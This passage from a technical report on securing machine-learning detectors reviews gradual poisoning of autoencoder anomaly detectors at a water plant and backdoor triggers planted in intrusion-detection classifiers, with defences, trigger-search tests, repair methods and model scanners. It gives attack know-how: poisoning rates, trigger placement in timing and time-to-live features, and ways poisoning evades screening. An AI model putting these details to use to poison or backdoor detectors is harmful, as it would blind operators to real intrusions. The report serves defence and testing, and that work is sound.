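| Size of the false change | Often far beyond the sensor's normal range | At most the width of the normal range |
| Signals in the model | Two, or four in some repeats | Three or four |
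| Sequence length | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Threshold | 0.2, with one repeat at 0.1 | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |
| Data for retraining | Falsified readings added to the existing training set | Falsified readings with the latest part of the training data |

Sequence length can't explain the earlier resilience, since the 2020 detector used a length of 2, at which every attack succeeded in 2021. The number of signals doesn't explain it either. In 2020, a model with four signals resisted even reduced versions of attacks 33 and 36, but in 2021 a model with the same four signals, threshold and sequence length missed both attacks after one or two samples. Adding related sensors, as Kravchik and Shabtai advised based on their results, therefore did not protect the model in the later test.

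The most likely explanation is the size of the false change. In one recorded attack, the sensor value reached 1.814, on a scale where the highest value in training was 1.0. Kravchik and Shabtai found that attacks this large were impossible to hide. But the retraining data, the scaling of the readings and the error at which training stopped also changed, and the two papers do not separate these effects.

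A detector can look robust in validation because the test attacks are too extreme. A simple alarm on the sensor's maximum would catch a value of 1.814, so detecting it is weak evidence that the autoencoder adds any protection. A false value within the normal range can do just as much damage, for instance if the sensor reports a low level while the tank is full. The company should therefore test each attack at several sizes, with both sudden and slow changes, and include false values that would be normal at another time of day. It should also state the sizes in the test report, because the results show resistance to poisoning only at those sizes.

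### Three mitigations and their costs

Kravchik and colleagues evaluated three ways to make poisoning harder. The first was to lower the detection threshold, which catches smaller attacks and forces the attacker to take smaller steps. In the centroid example, narrowing the accepted range from 10 units to 5 would halve how far each false reading could move the centroid.

A lower threshold can cause more false alarms. On the SWaT data, the threshold could go down to 0.05 without causing any, so setting it at 0.2 gave the attacker more room without preventing false alarms. Other plants may need a higher threshold. SWaT covers eleven days at one testbed, whereas the water company's detector runs through a month of wear and new settings before each retraining. The company could find its own lowest workable threshold by replaying several months of trusted normal data.

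The second mitigation was to use longer sequences. A false reading appears in many overlapping sequences, and the autoencoder must reconstruct all of them accurately for the attack to pass. Ordinary performance fell only slightly, with the average F1 score across the SWaT attacks dropping from 0.846 for single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40. Longer sequences seem worth this loss, but they aren't dependable. Although most attacks took longer to hide, six of the seven still succeeded at length 30.

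The third was to run two detectors in parallel, one with short sequences and one with long, and to raise an alert if either finds an anomaly. The attacker then has to poison both. Kravchik and colleagues tested this only on artificial signals, with one of their two methods:

| Detector | Samples needed, smaller attack (0.4) | Samples needed, larger attack (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length 2 | 5 | 8 |
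| Sequence length 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Both in parallel | 12 | 62 |

The pair was clearly harder to poison, especially with the larger attack. The company would have to train, test and store two models, and since either can raise an alert, the false-alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the two models' rates. The longer sequence also did worse on its own than the shorter one, contrary to the general pattern. It would be rash to expect the same gain at a real plant without a test on that plant's data.

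None of the three mitigations solves the problem. In the tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any attack, except where the design of the network's last layer capped its output. Mixing randomly chosen older data into each retraining increased the number of samples the attacker needed but did not change the overall findings. The mitigations mainly delay the attack, which is useful if somebody checks the detector in the meantime and can recognise a gradual change.

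### Research since 2025

Little recent work examines how to poison detectors that learn only from normal data. Ozbek and colleagues write that tampering with the training of industrial detectors has been studied directly much less than evasion, and the closest earlier work they cite is by Kravchik and colleagues, from 2021 and 2022. The Ozbek group's own tests, described earlier, added attack records to the training data all at once, so they do not cover an attacker who adapts to each retrained version.

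In those tests, Ozbek and colleagues also added random noise to as many as 10% of the normal training records, which barely affected any of the eleven detectors. They warn that this doesn't show robustness to biased, coordinated or persistent falsification of sensors. Random errors partly cancel out, while gradual poisoning pushes every reading in the same direction. The paper also reports how many attacks the detectors missed, which matters more to a plant than the F1 score. Three detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours missed more than 70% of the attack records in at least one condition.

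There is even less research on defences. As noted earlier, the screening method by Masakuna and colleagues may not stop a careful attacker. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) found that outlier filters removed poison designed to do the most damage, because it looked very different from genuine data, but did much worse against simple changes of label. That older study concerned classifiers trained on labelled data, so it supports only the general point that a careful attacker may get past screening.

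Two recent papers on related problems give further reason not to rely on screening. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) poisoned models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The poisoned data passed the screens they tried, including one for slow drift. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes falsified data that destabilise a control system without changing the anomaly score. Neither attack targets a detector, and an attack on a detector may be easier or harder to conceal.

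### Tests for every retrained candidate

Screening the incoming data may fail, so the company also needs to test what each retrained detector has learned. The evidence above supports three tests, which would help the company decide whether to release the detector.

#### A frozen reference set of attacks

The company replays the same attacks through every candidate and checks that each attack still raises an alert. It should freeze the reference set before the first retraining, record its hash, and give write access only to people who cannot change the training pipeline. If the company refreshed the set automatically with recent operating data, the set would no longer be separate from the training data.

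The company can build the set as Kravchik and colleagues did, by applying false changes to trusted normal recordings. It should also keep some recordings unaltered to measure false alarms. The recordings need an independent check, such as a manual measurement of the tank level. Comparing two sensors is weaker evidence because, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, redundant sensors protect against faults but not targeted attacks. Sensors at the same site usually have the same protection and often the same supplier, so an attacker who can reach one can probably reach the other.

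Replaying known attacks may not reveal the poisoning if the set lacks the one attack that a careful attacker has hidden, because the detector still catches the others. The company can reduce this risk with a sweep. For each sensor, it adds a false offset to the trusted recordings, increases the offset in small steps, and notes the smallest one that raises an alert. It then repeats this with offsets in the other direction. In the centroid example, for a recording at the original centre, the smallest upward offset that raises an alert would rise from just over 10 units to just over 15 after one month of poisoning, whichever attack the attacker planned to hide. The sweep covers only constant errors in one sensor at a time, so the set of replayed attacks still needs to include slow changes and some attacks on several sensors together. A backdoor would still need separate tests.

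The company should keep the scores as well as the verdicts. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and four successive versions score an attack at 0.60, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.24. All four raise an alert, but the next version may not.

#### Comparison with the first approved version

The company should compare every later version with the first approved one. For a centroid detector, it can measure how far the centre has moved. For an autoencoder, it should run both versions on the frozen set and compare their scores and sweep results rather than their weights, because two networks can have very different weights and behave almost identically. Suppose the smallest false offset the first version detects is 0.25 of the normal range, compared with 0.35 for last month's version and 0.40 for the candidate. The candidate is only slightly worse than last month's version, but its smallest detectable offset is 60%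 larger than the first version's.

If the company replaces a pump, the normal level may really move by 4 units, and a strict limit of 6 would then leave only 2 for everything else. A reviewer could accept the 4 units based on the maintenance record and an independent measurement, and apply the limit to the remaining movement. The reviewer shouldn't make the latest version the new baseline whenever a candidate fails, because doing that every month would return the company to comparing each version with the previous one. Keeping the first version and a list of accepted changes avoids this, and lets a later investigator see how much of the total movement has been explained.

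This comparison relies on the first version being sound. If the attacker falsified the original training data, every later version would be compared with a detector that already misses the attack. The original data should therefore get the most thorough physical checks, and the first version should detect every attack in the reference set before anyone approves it.

#### A record of every threshold change

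In the SWaT tests, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 removed the protection that longer sequences gave against attack 16. An operator might make the same change just to reduce false alarms. When the threshold changes, the company should record the old and new values, the reason and the person responsible, and repeat the tests on the reference set at the new value.

Automatic changes need the same record. Some training pipelines recalculate the threshold after each retraining from the errors on recent validation data. If those data contain falsified readings that the model reconstructs badly, the threshold rises without anyone deciding to raise it. To find out whether a missed attack is due to the new threshold or the retrained model, the company can test each candidate with both its own threshold and the first approved one. If the candidate detects the attack only with the first approved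 threshold, the new threshold caused the miss. If it misses the attack with both thresholds but the first approved version detects it, the cause is what the model has learned since.

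## Two tests for hidden triggers in network intrusion detectors

Replaying a frozen set of attacks won't reveal a backdoor, because the replayed attacks do not carry the trigger. Two tests published in 2026 look for the trigger in the model's behaviour. Florian Spelter and colleagues at the defence company Thales describe one in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. Eirik Høyheim and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describe the other in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*.

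Both teams worked with supervised classifiers, so their results don't transfer directly to the water company's autoencoder. They would apply to an intrusion classifier if the company ran one on its computer network.

### Where a trigger can sit in a flow record

These classifiers receive flow records, not the content of network traffic. Each record summarises one exchange between two machines as a row of numbers, such as its duration, the number of packets in each direction and the time between packets. Monitoring equipment computes the records, so an attacker on the network cannot edit them directly but can change the traffic they summarise. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) calls timing a natural place for a trigger, because senders control when they send packets and small delays do not change the volume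 of traffic.

The Thales results are consistent with this. Spelter and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per record, and poisoned between 0.0005% and 1% of the training data. Triggers in the total or longest time between packets worked almost every time at very low poisoning rates. Triggers in the number of packets per second generally needed far more poisoned records.

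At the poisoning rate of 0.001% mentioned earlier, a backdoor's effectiveness depends on the feature and the type of attack. The team gives exact figures for only one series, on brute-force attacks, in which the attack success rate was 0.28 at 0.001%, 0.79 at 0.002% and 1.00 at 0.005%. The full dataset has about 16 million records. If the team used all of them, with its stated 80% for training, these rates correspond to roughly 130, 260 and 650 poisoned records. Even 650 would be very hard to find by reading through the data.

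### Changing one feature at a time

The Thales test starts with attack records and looks for the smallest change to a single feature that makes the model call most of them benign. It changes each feature in three ways:

- A shift adds the same amount to the feature's value in every record.
- An override replaces the value in every record with one fixed number.
- Sampling replaces the value with one drawn from benign records.

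For each feature i, the test tries changes of different sizes, δ, and measures the attack success rate, which here is the share of changed attack records that the model calls benign. It then records the smallest change that brings this rate up to a chosen level τ, such as 0.8:

δ*ᵢ = the smallest |δ| for which ASRᵢ(δ) ≥ τ

Suppose the company adds 2 units to the duration of each of 1,000 attack records, and the model now classifies 640 of them as benign. With 3 units, it classifies 830 as benign. If the company tried no sizes in between, δ* for duration is 3.

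Spelter and colleagues suggest several ways to save time, including testing only a sample of the records and stopping as soon as the success rate reaches τ. They also suggest searching only features that vary a lot or that experts consider relevant, which seems risky. The Norwegian team put its trigger in the time-to-live, a number in each packet that each router reduces by one so that lost packets do not circulate forever. The time-to-live hardly varies in that team's data, so a search limited to highly variable features would skip it.

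Testing the suspect model alone gives a poor ranking. In one experiment, the Thales team planted the trigger in the number of backward packets per second, which is the rate at which replies come back, and ranked the features by the smallest change needed:

| Rank | Feature | Smallest change (δ*) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward packets, variation in time between them | 0.478 | 0.804 |
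| 2 | All packets, shortest time between them | 0.589 | 0.806 |
| 3 | All packets, average time between them | 0.803 | 0.805 |
| 4 | All packets, variation in time between them | 0.926 | 0.824 |
| 21 | Backward packets per second (poisoned) | 4.000 | 0.987 |

Twenty features needed a smaller change than the poisoned one. A classifier that uses timing to recognise attacks will change its output when the timing changes, whether or not it has a backdoor. The poisoned feature has the highest success rate of the five, but the team warns that clean models can also show high rates for some features. An analyst therefore needs to know how a clean model would respond to the same changes.

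### Comparison with a distilled reference model

To find out, Spelter and colleagues build a reference model with the same architecture as the candidate. They train it by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour, on a small subset of data that they assume to be sound. They then run the same search on both models and calculate two differences for each feature:

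Dᵢ = |δ*ᵢ(candidate) − δ*ᵢ(reference)|

Aᵢ = |ASRᵢ(candidate) − ASRᵢ(reference)|

Here ASRᵢ is the highest attack success rate that any of the three kinds of change achieved. Because the two differences have different scales, the team divides each by the largest value found for any feature, which gives dᵢ = Dᵢ / max D and aᵢ = Aᵢ / max A. The final score is:

Scoreᵢ = (dᵢ + aᵢ + √(dᵢ² + aᵢ²)) / 3

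The table shows the three highest-scoring features in two of the experiments:

| Trigger planted in | Feature | D | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | Flow duration | 5.80 | 0.1625 | 1.070 |
| Flow duration | Shortest active period | 0.00 | 0.1850 | 0.667 |
| Flow duration | Variation in time between packets | 3.96 | 0.0350 | 0.527 |
| Total time between backward packets | Backward packets per second | 3.38 | 0.0985 | 0.914 |
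| Total time between backward packets | Total time between backward packets | 3.24 | 0.0985 | 0.889 |
| Total time between backward packets | Longest time between backward packets | 0.00 | 0.1685 | 0.667 |

In the first row, 5.80 is the experiment's largest D, so d = 1. The largest A is 0.1850, so a = 0.1625/0.1850 = 0.878. The square root is √(1² + 0.878²) = 1.331, and the poisoned feature's score is (1 + 0.878 + 1.331)/3 = 1.070. The next-highest feature scored 0.667. The comparison also raised backward packets per second from 21st to first when that feature contained the trigger, with a score of 0.986.

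The team claims that the poisoned feature consistently scored much higher than the others, separating it unambiguously. The second experiment in the table contradicts this, because the poisoned feature ranked second, behind an unpoisoned one. The two features are closely related, since longer gaps between replies usually mean fewer replies per second. A model that learns a trigger in one may therefore become sensitive to the other. The ranking works best as a shortlist for an analyst, who would still find the trigger by examining the top few features. A script that deletes suspicious training records based on the top feature alone could delete the wrong ones.

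The score also cannot show that a model is clean. The feature with the largest A gets a = 1, and therefore a score of at least (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.667, even if the difference is tiny. The same applies to the feature with the largest D. Two clean models would almost always differ slightly, so one feature would still get a seemingly high score. The company should keep the raw differences and compare them with those between several models trained on trusted data from different random starting points. A difference much larger than any of these would be worth investigating.

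The formulas could mislead a reviewer in two ways. First, both differences ignore direction. D is 5 whether the reference needs a change of 6 units and the candidate only 1, or the reverse, but only the first case suggests a backdoor that makes attacks look benign. Second, D is undefined if either model never reaches τ. This could easily happen with a strong trigger, because a sound reference may never reach τ however much that feature changes. Spelter and colleagues do not explain how they score this case. A sensible rule would be to flag any feature for which only the candidate reaches τ.

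### Where the trusted data come from

The comparison depends on the quality of the reference model. Spelter and colleagues do not state how large their trusted subset was, or which model served as the teacher in distillation. If the subset is small, the reference may respond differently because it has seen fewer kinds of traffic. If the suspect model was the teacher, the reference could inherit its backdoor. Both would then respond to the trigger in much the same way, and the comparison would miss it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found with image models that distillation on clean data removes ordinary triggers but not those based on patterns already common in clean data. The company can avoid this problem by training the reference directly on trusted labels, without a teacher, if it has enough of them.

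Even widely used labels can be wrong. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) reports many previously undocumented errors in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset that the Thales team used. York University's *Large-Scale Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CSE-CIC-IDS2018)* is a corrected version. Its makers assigned attack labels by the attacker's network address instead of by time, which mainly corrected the labels of denial-of-service attacks. The errors were ordinary mistakes, but a reference model trained on them would learn them. The Thales experiments would be worth repeating on the corrected data, especially because the clean model confused some denial-of-service attacks with brute-force attacks.

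The water company could instead run known attacks on a closed test network and record the traffic. It would then know which machine sent each packet and could label the records much more confidently. Benign traffic is harder to verify, because recordings from the working network may contain an unnoticed intrusion.

### Triggers that combine several features

The search changes one feature at a time, but a trigger may need several features to change together. The Thales team tested two such triggers. One combined flow duration with the total time between forward packets. It succeeded 80% of the time for brute-force attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.002%, and every time for two other types of attack at 0.005%. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

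The other trigger combined forward packets per second with total packets per second. Each feature alone made a fairly weak trigger, but the combination was almost fully successful even at the lowest poisoning rates tested. The search could therefore rank both features low, because each has little effect on its own.

Spelter and colleagues report how well these combined triggers worked but not whether their test found them. They acknowledge that spreading a trigger over several features may weaken the signal from each one. They searched one feature at a time because a joint search was unstable across features with very different scales. A joint search would also need many more trials. With 80 features and 20 sizes of shift, searching single features takes 80 × 20 = 1,600 trials. Searching all pairs would take 1,264,000, because there are 3,160 pairs, each with 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of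 sizes.

Changing the traffic instead of the features would take less work. The company could take recorded attacks, delay their packets by various amounts, recompute the flow records and compare how the candidate and the reference classify them. A single delay changes the duration, the time between packets and the packets per second together, as it would in a real attack. This would also avoid testing impossible records, such as a flow whose duration doubles while its packet count and packets per second stay the same. It would cover only the kinds of change the company thinks of, so the search by feature would still be useful.

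### Grouping records by their effect on the model

The Thales test needs no examples of the trigger, because it makes its own changes. Other methods look for poisoned records already in the data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known of these. The method relies on the idea that a backdoored network may label an ordinary benign record benign because of its general features, but a poisoned record benign because of the trigger.

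An activation is the output of one neuron for one input. Activation clustering collects the activations of the last hidden layer for every training record, sorts the records by class and reduces each record's activations to a few numbers. It then splits each class into two groups of similar records. The splitting method, k-means, always produces two groups, poisoned or not, so the analyst needs a further check:

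- The size of the groups may give the poison away. In most of the poisoned classes that Chen and colleagues analysed, about 15% of the records were poisoned and the groups split 15 to 85. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70.
- The silhouette score measures how well the groups are separated, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.13, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
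- The analyst can also train a new model without the suspicious group and ask it to classify that group. If it assigns most of the records to another class, their labels were probably false. This worked best.

Chen and colleagues identified nearly all the poisoned records among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. But they poisoned between 10% and 33% of the affected class, thousands of times the rates in the Thales tests. With only a few hundred poisoned records among millions, a split into two groups would more likely reflect an ordinary difference in the traffic.

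Later work also found weaknesses in activation clustering at higher rates. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, do not separate well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the method rated many sets of clean images as more suspicious than sets that contained triggers. *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) tested intrusion detectors and found that the method did not separate attacks carrying its trigger from benign traffic; the silhouette score was 0.62 for two groups and peaked at 0.73 for three.

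### Clustering by each feature's contribution

Høyheim and colleagues extended activation clustering. They group records by how much each input feature contributed to the prediction, so the result identifies a feature as well as a group of records.

They can calculate these contributions exactly because of the type of network they use. Each neuron in its hidden layers either passes on a weighted sum of its inputs or outputs zero. For any one record, the neurons that output zero have no effect, and what remains of the network is itself a weighted sum of the input features. If xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in record i, and βᵢⱼ is its weight in that sum, the contribution is:

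φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ

Suppose negative totals mean "benign". If the time-to-live has a value of 2 and a weight of −4, it contributes −8. If no other feature contributes more than 1 in either direction, the model has classified the record as benign almost entirely because of its time-to-live. A network analyst would find this odd, because the time-to-live is normally a weak indicator of whether traffic is an attack.

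The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the contributions for all records that the model calls benign.
2. Reduce them to a few dimensions and group similar records. The team uses a clustering method called HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups, does not need to know their number in advance and can leave unusual records out.
3. Treat the largest group as normal. For every other group, calculate the average contribution of each feature, subtract the average in the largest group and square the result. Sort the features by this number.
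4. Inspect the records in the group by hand, looking for suspicious patterns in the top features, such as a value that keeps repeating.

The team tested this on a dataset of about 1.9 million flow records from simulated attacks on a small enterprise. Its classifier had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The team planted a trigger in 1% of the data and changed the labels of malicious records with the trigger to benign. The trigger was a maximum time-to-live of 66 in the first experiment, and a maximum of 66 with a minimum of 61 in the second.

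| | Trigger in one feature | Trigger in two features |
|---|---|---|
| Records with the trigger, in the separate group | 3,233 | 3,143 |
| Records with the trigger, in the largest group | 3 | 430 |
| Attacks without the trigger, correctly classified | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Attacks with the trigger, correctly classified | 5.19% | 0.00% |

In both experiments, the method formed two main groups, which differed most in the features containing the trigger. Every record in the smaller group had the trigger value, so the analyst had little trouble recognising it. The trigger that used two features was somewhat harder to isolate, and 12% of its records ended up in the largest group.

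The experiment with one feature also shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. When the team put the trigger into all the test records, the model missed about 95% of attacks, but overall accuracy fell only from 99.29% to 97.79% because attacks were a small share of the records.

These triggers were easy to detect. The normal maximum time-to-live in this dataset was between 62 and 64, so a simple check for values outside that range would have flagged the trigger value of 66 without analyzing the network. The Thales triggers used timing features, which vary so much in normal traffic that a trigger could lie within the usual range. The Norwegian team did not test a trigger of that kind. It also planted the backdoors itself, using a single synthetic dataset, and recommends testing models that someone else has poisoned.

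### What a suspicious group can and cannot reveal

The method needs data that contain the trigger, though not necessarily the original training set. A company that trained its own classifier on a poisoned download has such data if it kept them, which is another reason to give archiving training data a higher priority than SP 800-218A does. A company that bought a finished model usually has no such data, and its own clean recordings would form groups that reflect only ordinary differences in traffic.

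An unusual group can come from a backdoor or from an accidental pattern that the model has learned too strongly, and Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) found such an accidental pattern in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*. They plotted how their classifiers' predictions changed as they set one feature to different values. The plots showed the backdoor they had planted in the variation of the time-to-live, but also a strong dependence on the average time-to-live, which nobody had planted. Attack traffic and normal traffic had different time-to-live values in both public datasets they used.

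Bachl and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit an accidental pattern just as easily as a planted one. The company therefore should not release the model in either case. The cause matters for the investigation, since a planted trigger means that somebody had access to the data and may have changed other records too.

### Repairing a model after finding the trigger

Both teams also tried to remove the backdoors. Spelter and colleagues used fine-pruning. They compared how each neuron responds to records with and without the trigger, and disabled the neurons most involved in the backdoor until the attack success rate fell below a chosen limit. They then trained the remaining network briefly on new, clean data. The results for brute-force attacks were:

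| Share of training data poisoned | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.010% | 0.050% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before repair | 0.28 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attack success after repair | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The repair worked well in four of the five cases. In the fifth, where the poisoning rate was 0.005%, about one in four attacks with the trigger still got through. The team notes that this was the lowest rate at which the backdoor always worked, but that does not explain why the repair failed there and succeeded at higher rates. The company should therefore retest every repaired model with the trigger.

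Høyheim and colleagues removed the backdoor without further training. They first found the active paths common among records in the suspicious group. An active path is a chain of connections from an input feature to the output that runs only through neurons switched on for a given record. They then set to zero the weights on those paths that connect the trigger features to the first hidden layer. The repaired models correctly classified 90.91% of attacks with the one-feature trigger and 90.48% with the two-feature trigger, up from 5.19% and 0.00%.

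The repair barely reduced ordinary detection. On attacks without the trigger, accuracy fell from 91.34% to 90.91% in the first experiment and did not change in the second. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 231 attack records (211/231 = 91.34% and 210/231 = 90.91%). If the test was that small, the classifier detected just one fewer attack after the first repair, but the test could not measure such losses precisely. The loss may also have been small partly because the trigger was in the time-to-live, and a classifier can do without some of that information. It would probably lose more accuracy if the trigger were in flow duration or another feature that it needs.

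Earlier attempts were less successful. Bachl and colleagues also planted a time-to-live trigger in a neural network for intrusion detection, but pruning did not remove the backdoor. Further training on clean data weakened it only slightly and took longer than training a new model. They had pruned the neurons least active on clean data, without using knowledge of the trigger, and most neurons served both the backdoor and normal classification. Pruning helped noticeably only when they pruned the first layer and then trained the network further. This fits the Norwegian result, where removing connections into the first layer was enough. Knowing the trigger probably explains much of the improvement since 2019, so repair is likely to be unreliable if the company has only a vague suspicion. Even recent methods may fail against more complex triggers. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025)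 spread a trigger across many features of tabular data and found that fine-pruning often left the attack success rate high.

If the company still has its training data, correcting the data is safer than editing the network. The company can remove the poisoned records and train a new model. It should remove every record with the trigger value, not just the suspicious group, because in the second Norwegian experiment that group missed 430 of the 3,573 records with the trigger. If the same proportion held throughout that training set, removing only the group would leave the trigger in about 0.12% of the data, far more than the Thales backdoors needed. Chen and colleagues offer a faster alternative: restore the correct labels and continue training on those records. In their test on handwritten digits, this took 14 rounds of training instead of 80, and the error rate fell from about a third to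 below 2% for every digit.

Editing the network makes more sense when the company cannot retrain, or needs a temporary fix while it retrains. In either case, the result is a new model, which has to pass all the usual tests before release.

### The two tests compared

The tests suit different situations, but a company that trains its own classifier can run both, using the contribution test on its full training set and the comparison on a smaller trusted set. If both flag the same feature, the finding is much stronger. Even if neither finds anything, the model may still have a backdoor, particularly one triggered by a combination of features whose individual values are normal.

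| | Comparison with a distilled reference (Spelter and colleagues) | Clustering of feature contributions (Høyheim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | The candidate model, labelled attack records and a trusted subset for training the reference | The weights of a network of a suitable type, and data in which enough records carry the trigger |
| Finds | A shortlist of features to which the candidate responds differently from the reference | A group of records that the model calls benign for an unusual reason, the features responsible and often the trigger value |
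| Misses | Possibly triggers that need several features at once, and any backdoor that the reference shares | Triggers absent from the data, and possibly very rare ones or those within the normal range |
| Can wrongly flag | Features related to the poisoned one, and ordinary differences between two sound models | Accidental patterns in the data and overfitting |
| Costs | Training a second model and running thousands of trials on both | One pass through the data, the clustering and an analyst's time |
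| Evidence so far | One dataset with known labelling errors; rankings published only for triggers in one feature | One synthetic dataset; two triggers, both outside the normal range |

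## Scanning a model that someone else trained

Both tests in the previous section need data that a buyer often lacks. Suppose the water company buys or downloads an intrusion classifier and receives the weights and a few hundred clean records, but none of the training data. The company can still use a model scanner, a tool that examines a trained model for signs of a backdoor.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop tools for detecting poisoned models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of how they were trained.

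### Three kinds of scanner

Most current scanners build on ideas that researchers published before 2025. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, it searches for a patch that makes the model assign clean images to t. The patch has a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel it covers, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new values. An image x becomes:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

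The search then minimises this quantity, averaged over the clean images:

L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

Here L measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from class t, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. A clean model usually needs a large patch before it classifies every image as a cat. If the model has been poisoned so that a small trigger has the same effect, the search should find a small patch.

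Neural Cleanse then checks whether any class needs an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 20, 88, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 106 and 110 pixels. The median is 98, and the median distance from it is 5.5. The anomaly index divides each mask's distance from the median by 1.4826 times that median distance. For the 20-pixel mask, the index is 78/(1.4826 × 5.5) ≈ 9.6. Neural Cleanse flags a small mask if its index exceeds 2, so this model fails the check.

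The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on images of every class. But in TrojAI's test models, some triggers changed the colour of the whole image, and others worked on only one class. To find a single-class trigger, a scanner may have to search every pair of original and target classes, which means 90 searches instead of 10 for a model with ten classes.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), published in 2021, trains a classifier to detect backdoors in other models. The tester trains many small models, some clean and some with various backdoors, and records their outputs on the same set of inputs. The classifier learns to distinguish the two groups by these outputs, and the tester then applies it to the suspect model's outputs on the same inputs. This method doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, but it may miss a backdoor unlike those in the training examples. It can also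 take a lot of computation. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) notes that two related methods used more than 1,000 models each.

MM-BD (2024) checks a model for backdoors by comparing the maximum margins of its classes. The margin for a class is the model's score for that class minus its highest score for any other. For each class, MM-BD searches for an input that makes the margin as large as possible. The search starts from random values, so it doesn't need any clean samples. A backdoor tends to give its target class an unusually large maximum margin, whatever the trigger looks like.

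### The Rayan contest

A contest on trustworthy AI, hosted by Sharif University of Technology in Iran, shows how well such scanners do under a buyer's conditions. Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, describe the contest and their own entry, which came second in the track on backdoored models. Entrants had to write a program that classified image models as clean or backdoored under these rules:

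- The program received the model and a clean sample equal to 1% of its training data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training images in ten classes, this means 500 images, or about 50 per class.
- It had one minute per model on a single graphics card.
- Entrants knew neither the type of attack nor the trigger. The attacker could poison the data and influence the training, and some triggers could differ from image to image.
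- The organisers ran the programs on a private set of models and scored them by the share they classified correctly.

Nafisi and colleagues started from MM-BD, which they report to be about 60% accurate. Their competition entry reached 78%, compared with 79% for the winning team, 74% for the third-placed team and 65% for the tenth-placed team.

Their entry kept the idea behind MM-BD but started the search from the values that real clean images produce in an early layer of the network, instead of from random values. It adjusted those values to make the model as confident as possible in each class. It then set aside the highest class score, fitted an exponential distribution to the rest, and classified the model as backdoored if the highest score had a p-value below 0.08.

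For example, suppose the highest of ten scores is 7 and the other nine average 2. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, a single draw exceeds 7 with a probability of e^(−7/2) ≈ 0.03, which is below the 0.08 threshold, so the model fails. The scanner's false-alarm rate can be much higher than 0.08, because the highest of ten independent draws would exceed the 8% point more than half the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). Nafisi and colleagues do not mention a correction for this.

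The winning entry clearly beat the baseline but still misjudged 21 of every 100 models. The published results do not separate missed backdoors from false alarms, which matter differently in a release decision. The one-minute limit may have lowered the scores. A buyer could scan one model overnight, but the contest gives no evidence of how much the extra time would help.

### Ordering a model to test its provider

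A semantic backdoor responds to a kind of content instead of an added pattern. One model that Berta and colleagues built classified any picture of fruit or vegetables as a horse. Such a backdoor has no small patch for a scanner to reconstruct.

One solution is mystery shopping, in which a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training service without revealing that the order is a test. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own reference models. In the main experiments, it trained 14 clean models and 14 with semantic backdoors, using backdoor content different from the provider's.

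To compare two models, the authority gives both the same images and measures how much their raw class scores differ. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean reference models. The authority chooses the cut-off that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, using Youden's J:

J = share of poisoned models caught + share of clean models passed − 1

The table compares this method with two earlier scanners. J is about 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. When half the models are poisoned, accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so a J of 0.86 means 93% accuracy, or 26 of 28 models classified correctly. In adversarial training, the provider trains the model on slightly altered images so that small changes do not affect its answers. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes.

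| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference models, on ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| K-Arm (reconstructs a small trigger) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
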